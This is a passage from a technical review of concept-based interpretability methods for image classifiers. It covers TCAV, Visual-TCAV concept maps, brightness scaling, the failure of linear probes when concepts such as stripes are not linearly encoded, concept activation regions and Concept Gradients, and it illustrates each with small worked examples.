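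Pahde and colleagues nevertheless recommend the difference of means, because trained probes have the opposite fault. A probe's weights separate the examples partly by cancelling out unrelated variation, which turns them away from the shift that the concept causes. They measured this by inserting artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and comparing each picture's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older network, the difference of means was closer to the true shift, while the trained probe separated the pictures better.

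TCAV moves activations along the direction, so the direction should match the shift that the concept causes. A concept map uses a dot product to detect whether the concept is present, so separation matters more. Pahde and colleagues' result is therefore a good argument for using the difference of means in TCAV, but a weaker one for using it in maps.

The direction also varies with the choice of examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat it as a random vector. On average it equals μ₂ − μ₁, the difference between the true means of the concept and non-concept pictures, and its sampling noise has the covariance

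Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the activations vary within the non-concept and concept pictures, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures. With 500 random pictures and 30 concept pictures, a channel that has nothing to do with the concept typically still gets a weight of about 0.19 times its own standard deviation.

In practice this noise seems tolerable. When De Santis and colleagues cut the number of striped examples from 120 to 30, the attribution to "zebra" changed by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they did not change the negative examples in that test. Adding more pictures reduces the noise, but it does not settle which kind of negative picture to use. That choice changes μ₁ itself, and Schnoor and colleagues stress that it is rather arbitrary.

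### Weighting the feature maps

The difference of means has one number for every channel at every position. Visual-TCAV averages these over positions, which leaves one weight pᵢ per channel i. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that averaging the activations over positions first and then taking the difference of means gives the same weights, because the order of averaging doesn't matter. With a trained probe, however, averaging the weights after training generally gives a different vector from training the probe on averaged activations.

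Averaging assumes that a channel represents the same thing wherever it is active. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking this by plotting the size of the CAV at each position, since a CAV can depend on where the concept usually appears in the pictures. Discarding that dependence helps with stripes, but it would not work for "the left indicator light is on", as the driving experiments showed.

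The map itself is a weighted sum at each position s:

M(s) = ReLU( Σᵢ pᵢ Fᵢ(s) )

Here Fᵢ(s) is the value of channel i at position s, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the dot product of the weights with the activations at one position, so the method applies the same linear detector at every position. This is the second step that relies on linearity. It assumes that each channel adds its evidence separately, so it cannot detect a pattern that requires exactly one of two channels to be active.

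The map also applies a direction learned from whole images to single cells. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, describes locating a concept from image-level labels as hard. An earlier method, Net2Vec, avoided the problem by training its weights on single cells, with outlines of the concept as the target.

Other recent methods follow much the same recipe:

- *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) computes a score for every concept in each of 49 cells and subtracts the average over all concepts before applying the ReLU. A cell is then highlighted for "red face" if it scores higher for that than for the average concept, so the map depends on which other concepts are on the list.
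- *Why Fake?* applies a concept detector in each cell and keeps only a yes or a no, which hides how close the decision was.
- Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, use as weights the gradients of a concept score with respect to the feature maps, averaged over positions. If the score were a linear function of the channel averages, these gradients would be the same for every picture, and the result would be Visual-TCAV's weighted sum. Their score comes from a small non-linear network, so the weights change from picture to picture. A weighted sum of feature maps thus does not require one direction that holds for all pictures.

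### Setting the brightness

A raw map has no natural scale. The simplest remedy stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, but then some cell is fully lit in almost every picture, whether or not the concept is there. Visual-TCAV instead takes two fixed levels from the examples:

M̂(s) = ( clip(M(s), ℓ, u) − ℓ ) / (u − ℓ)

The clip function replaces values below ℓ with ℓ and values above u with u. To find u, De Santis and colleagues make a map for each concept picture, compute its contraharmonic mean (the sum of the squares divided by the sum), and take the median over the pictures. They find ℓ in the same way from the negative pictures. The contraharmonic mean gives more weight to high values than the ordinary mean does. For a map with the values 2, 0, 0 and 0, the contraharmonic mean is 2 and the ordinary mean is 0.5.

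De Santis and colleagues compared these scaling methods on a network trained on pictures with small letter tags at known positions. On pictures without the "C" tag, the map for "C" had an average brightness of 0.003 with the fixed levels and 0.44 with per-picture stretching. On pictures with the tag, the two methods located it about equally well. An analyst who looks only at pictures that contain the concept would therefore miss the fault in per-picture stretching.

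A brightness of 0.5 means that the weighted sum lies halfway between the typical levels of the negative and the positive examples. It can be read as "half as much stripe" only if the activations move along the direction in proportion to the amount of stripe, which nobody checks when making the map.

The fixed levels can also make a bad direction look decisive. If the direction barely distinguishes the two sets of examples, ℓ and u almost coincide, and dividing by the tiny gap u − ℓ turns slight differences into fully lit and fully dark cells. It would be useful to print this gap beside the map, measured on pictures not used to set the direction.

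The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid becomes a square 32 pixels wide. This assumes that a cell reflects the part of the picture beneath it, but *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that units in late layers can respond to much larger regions, or to the whole picture. It instead traces a channel's activation back to the pixels. Earlier layers give finer maps, but they often encode concepts such as "car" less well.

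### Any direction gives a map

A layer with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid is enough to show what a map can hide. For one picture, channel 1 has the value 2 at the top left, channel 2 has the value 2 at the bottom right, and all other values are 0. Suppose good examples of a concept give the weights (1, −0.5). For comparison, we swap these weights to get (−0.5, 1), without looking at any examples.

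| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, weights (1, −0.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Map after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, weights (−0.5, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first map highlights the top left and the second the bottom right, and both are equally crisp. This is because the network had learned to respond to particular things, so each channel's feature map was already concentrated in one place. A mixture of such channels tends to be concentrated too. An arbitrary direction therefore often highlights something that looks like an object or part of one. A viewer who expects stripes may well see them there, and can't tell from the map alone that the vector is meaningless.

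Ordinary saliency maps have a similar problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could only guess on new digits, yet for most of the saliency methods they tried, its map for a picture of a zero looked much like the map from a properly trained network. The zero's shape came from the input and appeared in the maps regardless of what the network had learned.

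A bad direction sometimes produces a blank map. In the experiment with letter tags, the network had not reliably learned the "Z" tag, and the maps for "Z" were almost completely dark, even on pictures that contained it. Those dark maps were correct, but the method doesn't reliably produce them for bad directions. The maps stayed dark even with per-picture stretching, which would have brightened any remaining differences, so the weighted sums must have been negative nearly everywhere before the ReLU set them to zero. This depends on the signs of the weights. In the two-channel example, the map is blank only if both weights are zero or negative. If we chose each sign by coin toss, three out of four directions would light up at least one cell.

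A better safeguard is to compare the map with maps made the same way from shuffled labels or random sets of pictures. If those maps look just as convincing, the original map is no evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

### Splitting the probe's score over positions

Visual-TCAV's map has no exact relation to the score of any probe, because it leaves out the constant *b* and discards the negative values. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a map that does. It keeps a separate weight vᵢ(s) for each channel and position and shares the constant equally among the N positions:

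φ(s) = b/N + Σᵢ vᵢ(s) Fᵢ(s)

The values of this map add up to the probe's score. Summing b/N over the N positions gives b. Summing the other term over all positions adds up every weight times its activation, which is the dot product *v* · *a*. The total is *v* · *a* + b, which is how the probe's score is defined.

In the two-channel example, suppose the probe has weights (1, −0.5) at every position and a constant of −0.4. Its score is 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each cell receives −0.1 from the constant, so the map has 1.9 at the top left, −1.1 at the bottom right and −0.1 in the other two cells, which also adds up to 0.6. Setting the top left activations to zero lowers the score by 2, the amount they contributed.

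The construction depends on linearity. A linear score is a sum with a separate term for each position, so there is only one natural way to divide it among positions, apart from the constant. If a probe multiplied an activation at the top left by one at the bottom right, the product would depend on both positions, and dividing it between them would need a further rule, such as integrated gradients.

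Sharing the constant equally is a convention. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention an alternative that subtracts the average activations of a background set of pictures before multiplying by the weights. The resulting values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the average score. The integrated gradients of Sundararajan and colleagues give the same values for a linear probe if the average activations are the baseline. This map differs from the equal-share map only by a pattern that is the same for every picture. Both maps therefore show the same differences between pictures, but they may differ in which cells of a single picture are positive.

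The arithmetic thus makes the map faithful to the probe, at least for the layer's activations. This doesn't extend fully to the pixels, because changing the pixels beneath one cell usually changes the activations in other cells too. The displayed map is also less exact, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge it, smooth it and remove the negative values. In the example, the visible part then adds up to 1.9 instead of 0.6.

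The proof holds for any weights. With the swapped weights (−0.5, 1) and the same constant, the score is again 0.6 and the map still adds up to it, with 1.9 now at the bottom right. The map's sum therefore matches the probe's score exactly whether or not the probe detects the concept. The formula also does not include the classifier.

### Combining the map with the class score

To estimate how much a concept contributes to a class, Visual-TCAV applies integrated gradients to the feature maps. The baseline is a layer with all activations at zero. De Santis and colleagues keep only the positive credits. They then rescale these so that their total is the rise in this class's score from the baseline divided by the largest such rise for any class, which puts the total between 0 and 1. If Gᵢ(s) is the rescaled credit of channel i at position s, the concept attribution is

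A = Σₛ M̂(s) × Σᵢ p̂ᵢ Gᵢ(s)

where p̂ᵢ are the channel weights with the negative ones set to zero and the largest scaled to 1. The inner sum counts the credit of channels associated with the concept, and the factor M̂(s) restricts it to places where the concept map is lit.

Integrated gradients can handle a non-linear function, so the credits Gᵢ(s) do not require the rest of the network to be linear. They depend little on the starting point of the path. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the zeros with average activations or random noise, the attributions changed by less than 0.03 on average in each network. The method assumes linearity when it represents the concept as a direction, which the formula uses once to select channels and once to select places.

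The attributions of different concepts don't add up to the prediction. The same activations in the same place can be attributed to both "car" and "wheel", so De Santis and colleagues warn against summing them.

*ConEx* builds its directions differently. It also takes a difference of means, but between 100 outlined regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts, which should keep more of the background out of the direction than whole pictures do. It scales the map by a single level, the highest value that the average concept example reaches, and has no lower level to subtract. To bring in the class, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and that passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it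 among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. With Rᵢ(s) as the share of channel i at position s, and M̂(s) now standing for the map scaled in ConEx's way, the map for one concept is

C(s) = M̂(s) × Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ) Rᵢ(s)

ConEx then adds up the maps of all the concepts associated with a class, each multiplied by

w = (P − P′) / P

where P is the predicted probability of the class and P′ is the probability after blanking out the region where the concept map exceeds its own average. (The published formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The weight w comes from an intervention and not from a direction, so it is some check on the rest. But the concept map chooses the region to blank out, so if the map highlights the wrong part of the animal, w measures the importance of the wrong part.

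*Why Fake?* measures contributions relative to an artificial set of activations that puts every concept detector exactly at its decision threshold, rather than to zero activation. A contribution therefore describes the effect of moving from this undecided state to the detectors' outputs for the image.

None of these combinations can make a meaningless direction meaningful, as the two-channel example shows for Visual-TCAV. Suppose the class score is the sum of the activations. Its rise from zero is 4, half from channel 1 at the top left and half from channel 2 at the bottom right. If this class has the largest rise, the rescaled credits are 0.5 and 0.5. Let the brightness levels be ℓ = 0 and u = 2 for both directions. The weights (1, −0.5) then select channel 1 and the top left cell, which gives an attribution of 0.5. The swapped weights select channel 2 and the bottom right cell, and also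 give 0.5. This number is correct for channel 2, which did supply half of the class score, but it is wrong to attribute it to a concept that no one had defined.

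## What the map shows when no single direction carries the concept

The swapped weights in the two-channel example were not derived from any concept examples. But an analyst who collects good examples and follows the procedure correctly can still get an equally meaningless direction if the layer has no direction for the concept. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concept Gradient* that concept-based methods usually assume linear separability, which does not hold in general.

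### Separating the classes but not the concept

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why we should not expect it to hold. The last step of a typical classifier is linear. From the activations h of the layer before it, the network computes a score α_k · h + β_k for each class k and picks the highest. The lion and tiger scores are equal where

(α_lion − α_tiger) · h + (β_lion − β_tiger) = 0

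which is the equation of a hyperplane. A successful classifier must therefore separate its classes by hyperplanes, but nothing in its training demands the same for stripes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with four classes, of which tigers and zebras are striped and lions and cows are not. Coordinates make the argument easy to check. Suppose the layer has two activations:

| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
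|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A linear function can pick out each class. The sum of the two activations is 2 for the tiger, −2 for the zebra and 0 for the other two animals, so a sum above 1 identifies a tiger and a sum below −1 identifies a zebra. The first activation minus the second identifies lions and cows in the same way.

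No linear function can pick out the striped animals. The tiger and the zebra lie exactly opposite each other, so when we add their probe scores, the weights cancel and leave 2*b*, where *b* is the probe's constant. The lion's and cow's scores also add up to 2*b*. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The four animals sit at the corners of a square with the striped ones on one diagonal, which is one of the two labellings that Cover's formula leaves out. A line can at best separate one corner from the other three. The rule "sum above 1" gets tigers, lions and cows right and zebras wrong, so its accuracy is 75%.

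Standard training would not find even that rule. With equal numbers of the four animals, logistic regression's loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, so the probe does no better than chance. The difference of means is also zero, because the striped and unstriped animals both average (0, 0).

Yet the layer contains enough information to recognise stripes. One unit in the next layer could add the two activations and replace negative results with zero, which gives 2 for tigers and 0 for the other animals. A second unit could do the same with the signs reversed, which gives 2 for zebras and 0 for the others. The sum of these two units is 2 for striped animals and 0 for unstriped ones, so the next layer would encode stripes linearly. The product of the two activations also distinguishes the groups: it is 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. If the layer included this product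 as a third activation, the difference of means would be (0, 0, 2), which separates striped from unstriped animals perfectly.

A linear probe can succeed even when a concept's activations form several clusters, as in that three-activation layer, where tigers and zebras remain far apart. The probe failed in the smaller layer because the unstriped animals lay between them. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) distinguishes the assumption that a hyperplane can separate the activations of different concepts from the assumption that a concept's activations are similar enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning. The third activation satisfies the first assumption, but the second remains doubtful because tigers and zebras still have opposite values on the other two activations.

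### Chance picks the direction

With real pictures, the difference of means is never exactly zero. Suppose an analyst collects 30 pictures of striped animals and gets 18 tigers and 12 zebras. If tigers and zebras are equally common, more than a third of samples this size are at least this unbalanced. The striped pictures then average (0.2, 0.2), and the CAV is also (0.2, 0.2) if the negative examples are equal numbers of lions and cows. Tigers score 0.4 along it, lions and cows 0, and zebras −0.4, so the concept map for "striped" highlights tigers but not zebras. If the sample had contained 12 tigers and 18 zebras, the map would have highlighted zebras but not tigers.

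Adding negative pictures does not help, because it reduces only their own share of the sampling noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that when the concept pictures are fixed, using ten times as many random pictures cuts the total variance of a difference-of-means CAV to a tenth. In the four-animal example, adding lions and cows would only make the CAV more stable at (0.2, 0.2), which is still wrong.

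Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept pictures and found that larger sets generally made the CAV more stable, though they warn that a large set can still represent the concept poorly. When a concept has its own direction, the CAV settles on it as pictures are added. Here the true difference is zero, so adding striped pictures would make the vector shorter, but its direction would not settle. If the pictures came from a source with slightly more tigers than zebras, the CAV would eventually settle on the direction of tigers.

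The significance test of Kim and colleagues also misses this problem, because it replaces the random pictures but keeps the striped ones. Suppose the zebra score is minus the sum of the two activations. Moving along (0.2, 0.2) then lowers the score for every zebra. The activations of lions and cows always sum to zero, so replacing them with other lions and cows never changes this result. The TCAV score of stripes for zebras would be 0 in all 500 runs, and stripes would appear, with high statistical significance, to count against "zebra". A better check is to collect the striped pictures more than once, because CAVs from two independent collections would point to different animals about half the time.

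The direction can also fail when the examples are consistent. If the analyst uses only zebras as examples of stripes, the CAV is (−1, −1). Zebras score 2 along it and lions and cows score 0, so a boundary at 1 classifies new pictures of these three animals without error. Tigers score −2, lower than the unstriped animals, and their map is blank. A viewer might conclude that the network does not detect a tiger's stripes, when the analyst has only found the layer's direction for "zebra". Sonthalia and colleagues found a real counterpart, in which concept directions held in one visual setting but not in another.

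Crabbé and van der Schaar report similar errors in real networks. They compared TCAV scores with the share of examples in each class that show the concept. For a bird species classifier, the correlation was 0.52, and the scores linked American crows, which are black, with yellow wings. A TCAV score measures how sensitive a class score is to the concept, not how common the concept is, so a low correlation does not prove that the direction is bad. Still, it is hard to see why evidence of yellow wings should favour "crow".

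### Telling the causes of a failed probe apart

A probe that does poorly on new pictures may have failed for several reasons, and the map looks different depending on the reason.

If the layer carries no information about the concept, the two sets of pictures differ there only by chance or in things that happen to accompany the concept. The map then highlights whatever matches those differences, or it may stay dark, as it did for the "Z" tag in the experiment by De Santis and colleagues.

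If the layer encodes the concept non-linearly, or in clusters that no hyperplane separates from the rest, the map typically shows one part of the concept and misses or reverses another, as with tigers and zebras. A non-linear probe on the same layer can test for this. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained linear and non-linear probes on networks that recognise handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The non-linear probes classified an input by how close its activations were to those of the examples. They were substantially more accurate than the linear probes on new examples, and their advantage was largest in the deepest layers.

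Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this pattern to deep layers having fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. That is probably only part of the explanation, because extra dimensions make it easier to split the training examples but do not guarantee accuracy on new ones. Their argument about the four animals suggests another reason. Deep layers gather each class into its own cluster, so examples of a concept shared by several classes can end up spread across those clusters.

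A curved probe's success shows that we can work out from the layer whether an animal is striped, but not that the layer responds to stripes as such. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow from the class, so a curved probe could succeed by recognising the species and learning which species the concept applies to. In the four-animal layer, such a probe could learn any division of the animals into two pairs, including one with no visual basis. Testing the probe on a striped animal absent from its training data, such as an okapi, would help to show whether the layer responds to stripes themselves or only to species.

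The analyst may also have chosen the wrong layer. In the bird classifier, some concept probes on two middle layers did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Nicolson and colleagues show that, for ImageNet classes including "car wheel", "dock" and "lionfish", the TCAV score of the same concept for the same class varied inconsistently between layers, and some scores were not significant. A map from one layer is therefore weak evidence about the network as a whole.

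The remedy is to train a linear probe on every layer. If a probe fails on one layer but succeeds on a later one, this implies that the earlier layer held the information in a non-linear form, because the later layer computes its activations from the earlier one. If a probe succeeds only on an earlier layer, this suggests that the network later discarded the information or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

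Even in a better layer, only part of the concept may stand out. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) examines the activations of single image patches in transformers and counts a patch containing a concept as well separated if it scores higher than 98% of patches without the concept. Separation improved with depth, but unevenly, and many pictures had at least one well-separated patch even where most patches with the concept were not well separated. A map from such a layer could highlight a few patches correctly and miss the rest of the object.

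Finally, the examples may be too few or poorly chosen. A few random pictures in the concept set do little harm when the CAV is a difference of means. When De Santis and colleagues added 30 random pictures to 30 concept pictures, the concept's attribution rose only slightly. If half the concept set is random, its average moves halfway towards the average of the random pictures, so the CAV becomes half as long but keeps its direction. Five clean pictures were enough for a rough estimate, though with a higher risk of misrepresenting the concept.

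Mistakes shared by the examples are worse, because they change the vector's direction. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, sorted photographs of skin lesions by how strongly another model detected a "blue-whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for. Only 41 of 33,126 photographs scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. As a result, the top and bottom quarters differed little in the veil (0.33 standard deviations) but considerably in visible blood vessels (1.22). A direction learned from those groups would probably track the vessels.

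To find out whether there are too few examples, the analyst can retrain the probe on growing numbers of them. If accuracy on new pictures keeps rising, more examples will help. If it levels off, the cause lies elsewhere. The tests together give a rough diagnosis:

| Cause of the failed probe | Non-linear probe, same layer | Linear probe, other layers | Linear probe, more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
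| Concept absent from the network | Fails | Fails | Stays near chance |
| Non-linear encoding or several clusters | Succeeds | May succeed | Levels off |
| Wrong layer | May succeed | Succeeds | Levels off |
| Too few examples | May fail | May fail | Improves |
| Misleading examples | May succeed at the wrong task | May succeed at the wrong task | Improves only with better examples |

The hardest diagnosis to establish is that the concept is absent, because even after every test has failed, a different probe or better examples might still detect it.

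### When the brightness scale collapses

When a direction barely separates positive examples from negative ones, the gap u − ℓ between Visual-TCAV's two brightness levels shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a good direction gives ℓ = 0.5 and u = 2.5. A cell with a raw value of 0.53 then gets a brightness of 0.015 and a cell with 0.49 gets 0, so both look dark. If a poor direction gives ℓ = 0.50 and u = 0.52, every cell at or below 0.50 is dark and every cell at or above 0.52 is fully lit. The first cell now looks like a perfect example of the concept, while the second is still dark. Dividing by the small range u − ℓ has turned a difference of 0.04, which may be pure noise, into the largest contrast the map can show.

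If the levels ℓ and u are equal, every cell becomes zero divided by zero. ℓ can also exceed u, because both are medians, and a direction that responds strongly to a minority of the positive examples raises their average response but not necessarily their median. In the published formula, clipping with ℓ above u sets every cell to u, so the brightness becomes (u − ℓ) / (u − ℓ) = 1 and the map is fully lit in every picture.

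The scaling also hides when the CAV is very short, a useful warning that the positive and negative averages nearly coincide. Multiplying the CAV by any positive number multiplies the raw map and both levels by the same number, which cancels in the division, so CAVs of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.002, 0.002) produce identical maps. In the sample with 18 tigers, the tigers appear at full brightness even though a few extra tiger pictures determined the CAV's direction.

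The range may not collapse even when the direction is meaningless, because De Santis and colleagues set the levels with the same examples that determine the direction. Before the ReLU removes negative values, the average score of the positive examples exceeds that of the negative ones by *p* · *p*, where *p* is the CAV averaged over positions. This is a sum of squares, so it is positive even if the CAV is pure noise.

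With 30 concept pictures, 500 random ones and 2,048 unrelated channels, noise alone would put the two averages about 8.5 standard deviations apart, while the expected gap on new pictures would be zero. Real channels are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the gap on the original pictures can still be large when the direction is useless. This is the reason to measure the gap on new pictures, and to make no map if it is close to zero.

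### Does poor accuracy give the failure away?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that the failures in this section are easy to detect, because a probe has poor accuracy when the layer doesn't encode the concept linearly. They consider it harder to notice when a probe scores well by using features correlated with the concept.

They are largely right when a trained probe is tested on a varied set of new pictures. In the four-animal layer, logistic regression would score about 50%, which is a clear warning against publishing the map. Measuring this takes little effort once the examples exist.

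However, a difference of means doesn't produce an accuracy score, and De Santis and colleagues suggest inspecting the map instead. The map may show no sign of a problem, as with the tigers at full brightness. The analyst can easily measure accuracy by scoring new pictures along the CAV and counting how many fall on the correct side of a threshold. Accuracy on the training pictures isn't enough, since the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues separated their training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts.

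The check also depends on which pictures are in the test. The probe trained on zebras scores 100% when the test has no tigers, but less when tigers are included. Even a concept that the network ignores could yield an accurate probe. The network with the letter tags labelled any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it contained a "Z". The negative examples for "Z" all contained one of the other two tags, so a probe could have identified the "Z" pictures by the absence of those tags, even if the layer did not respond to "Z". This may also explain the dark maps, since such a direction points away from "C" and "T" and towards nothing visible.

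Middling accuracy is the hardest to interpret. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes averaged 81%, but probes they trained without any examples of the concept still averaged 74%. A score between 75 and 80% could therefore come from a noisy direction for the concept, a direction for only one of its clusters, or features that accompany it. Significance tests don't help distinguish these, because all three can easily beat guessing.

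Accuracy for each group of pictures is more informative than overall accuracy. The rule that separates the tigers from the other animals is right about every tiger, lion and cow and wrong about every zebra. Another probe might be right about three quarters of the pictures of each animal. Both score 75% overall, but the first gives a usable map of stripes for tigers and a useless one for zebras, while the second is moderately unreliable for all four animals. If the groups aren't known in advance, the analyst can cluster the concept pictures by their activations and calculate the accuracy in each cluster.

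## Concept maps that do not need a linear boundary

A map drawn from a single direction requires the concept to be linearly encoded, because if a linear probe fails, the method has no direction for the concept. But some methods describe a concept by a region of activation space, a curved function or a few directions, and these can produce a map even where a linear probe fails. If we can trust those maps, linear encoding is a requirement only for single-direction methods.

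### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a condition they call concept smoothness. A layer meets it if we can divide its activation space into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and if nearby activations in a well-populated part of the space fall in the same region. The first region is called the concept activation region. It may consist of several clusters, so tigers and zebras can share the region for stripes even if unstriped animals lie between them.

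Closeness is measured by a kernel, a function of two sets of activations that equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ² ‖a − a′‖²)

The number γ controls how quickly it falls. Given N examples with the concept, a₁⁺ to a_N⁺, and N without it, a₁⁻ to a_N⁻, the concept density at a point a is

ρ(a) = (1/N) Σₙ κ(a, aₙ⁺) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(a, aₙ⁻)

The density is positive where examples with the concept are more concentrated around the point than examples without it, negative where they are less concentrated, and near zero far from all examples. In the four-animal layer, with γ = 1 and one example of each animal, the density is about 0.48 for the tiger and the zebra and about −0.48 for the lion and the cow.

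The single-direction approach is a special case in which the kernel is the dot product a · a′. The density is then a · (μ⁺ − μ⁻), the score along the difference of means, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two sets. With a nonlinear kernel, the gradient of the density still gives a direction in which the concept becomes more present, but that direction changes from point to point.

To make a map, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply integrated gradients to the density ρ(g(x)) instead of a class score. The pixels' credits then add up to the difference in density between the picture and a baseline. They used a black image as the baseline for handwritten digits and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for birds. A pixel with positive credit moves the picture towards the region where the concept is present.

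The paper's accuracy figures are for a support vector classifier, whereas the map comes from a density function. The classifier uses the same kernel but gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has no useful gradient to trace back to the pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar first built the density from only the examples that the classifier relies on. The resulting maps were often blank, probably because the kernel falls so fast with distance that few pictures were near any of those examples. They then used all the examples and tuned γ so that the sign of the density separated the two sets. A large enough γ can do this for any labelling, because each example is then close only to itself. Reports of such maps should therefore include the density's accuracy on new pictures.

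A kernel probe can also fail where a linear one succeeds. Suppose one activation is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones, while another varies from 0 to 10 with brightness. A striped picture of brightness 5 is at a distance of 1 from a plain picture of the same brightness, but about 5 from striped pictures of brightness 0 or 10. If the probe's only examples are that plain picture and those two striped ones, the density at the striped picture of brightness 5 is negative. A linear probe can avoid this error by giving brightness no weight. More examples would fix this case, but real layers have thousands of activations that vary for unrelated reasons.

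The advantage of kernel probes over linear ones was largest in deep layers, but it also depended on the network. On the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier built on Inception-v3, the kernel probes averaged 93% accuracy on new pictures. When Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50, the kernel probes reached 89%, only two points above the linear ones. Their digit classifier was an unusually hard case for linear probes, because its second-to-last layer represents ten digits with only five activations. If each digit were a single point in general position there, a hyperplane could produce 764 of the 1,024 possible yes-or-no labellings, by Cover's formula. A wider layer might have encoded the same concepts linearly.

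### Why matching concept frequency is not enough

Crabbé and van der Schaar also define the TCAR score, a counterpart to the TCAV score that measures the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. TCAR scores tracked the true frequency of a concept in each class much better than TCAV scores, with correlations of 1.00 against 0.60 for digits, 0.99 against 0.74 for heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 against 0.52 for birds. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks had learned the concepts as intended, despite what the TCAV scores suggested.

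However, an accurate probe almost guarantees a high correlation. If the probe classifies nearly every picture correctly, the fraction it labels as showing the concept must be close to the fraction that do show it. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the TCAR score depends on the classifier's later layers. If a network recognised zebras by the shape of the head and did not use the stripes that its earlier layers detect, TCAR would still be 1 for stripes and zebras. A method that correctly found no influence would correlate worse with concept frequency.

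The digit labels weaken the result further. Crabbé and van der Schaar assigned concepts to whole digits, so every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop, even a 2 written without one. A probe that recognises the digit can therefore reach a correlation of 1.00 without responding to loops.

In a further test, they cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto random scenes. The correlation dropped only from 0.86 to 0.82, so the probes were not relying mainly on the background, though they may still have been recognising the species.

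Crabbé and van der Schaar checked how the pixel maps for different concepts correlate, but did not compare the maps with outlines of the concepts. The correlation between the maps for "loop" and "curvature" was 0.71, which could come from overlap in the examples, since the two labels agree for eight of the ten digits. The concept maps also correlated only weakly with ordinary saliency maps for the class, with absolute values below 0.25. Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that the maps are specific to their concepts, but we would also expect it if the maps described the probe and had little to do with the classifier's decision.

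### Concept Gradients

The missing ingredient is the class score. Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, criticise TCAR for leaving it out and propose a measure that includes it. Let q(a) be the concept score that some smooth function computes from the activations, and s(a) the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. If there were only one activation, the chain rule would give the effect of the concept on the class score as

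ds/dq = (ds/da) × (da/dq) = s′(a) / q′(a)

With many activations, there are many ways to raise the concept score by one unit. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest change in the activations that would do so if q kept its current slope, which is ∇q / ‖∇q‖². The concept gradient is the rate at which the class score changes along that step:

CG(a) = ∇q(a) · ∇s(a) / ‖∇q(a)‖²

If the class score depends on the activations only through q, this quantity is exactly the derivative of the class score with respect to the concept. If q is linear, with weights *v*, the quantity becomes *v* · ∇s(a) / ‖*v*‖². TCAV's sensitivity divides by ‖*v*‖ instead of ‖*v*‖², so the two always have the same sign.

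The difference in scaling can matter when comparing the sizes of effects. Suppose a class score is 10a₀ + a₁ and two concepts have scores 100a₀ and a₁. The concept gradients, which measure how much the class score rises per unit increase in each concept's score, are 0.1 and 1. TCAV's sensitivities are 10 and 1, so the two methods rank the concepts in opposite orders. In experiments on trained networks, Bai and colleagues found that the choice of scaling made little difference.

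To obtain q, they copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy to predict the concepts, usually keeping its earlier layers frozen. They tested the method on three bird classifiers with 112 concepts, such as bill shape. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts by estimated importance and measured recall, the share of the bird's annotated attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would average 0.27. They did the same for whole species.

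| Network | Method | Concept accuracy | Recall per photograph | Recall per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | CAV | 0.709 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| Inception-v3 | Concept Gradients | 0.791 | 0.612 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | CAV | 0.727 | 0.557 | 0.592 |
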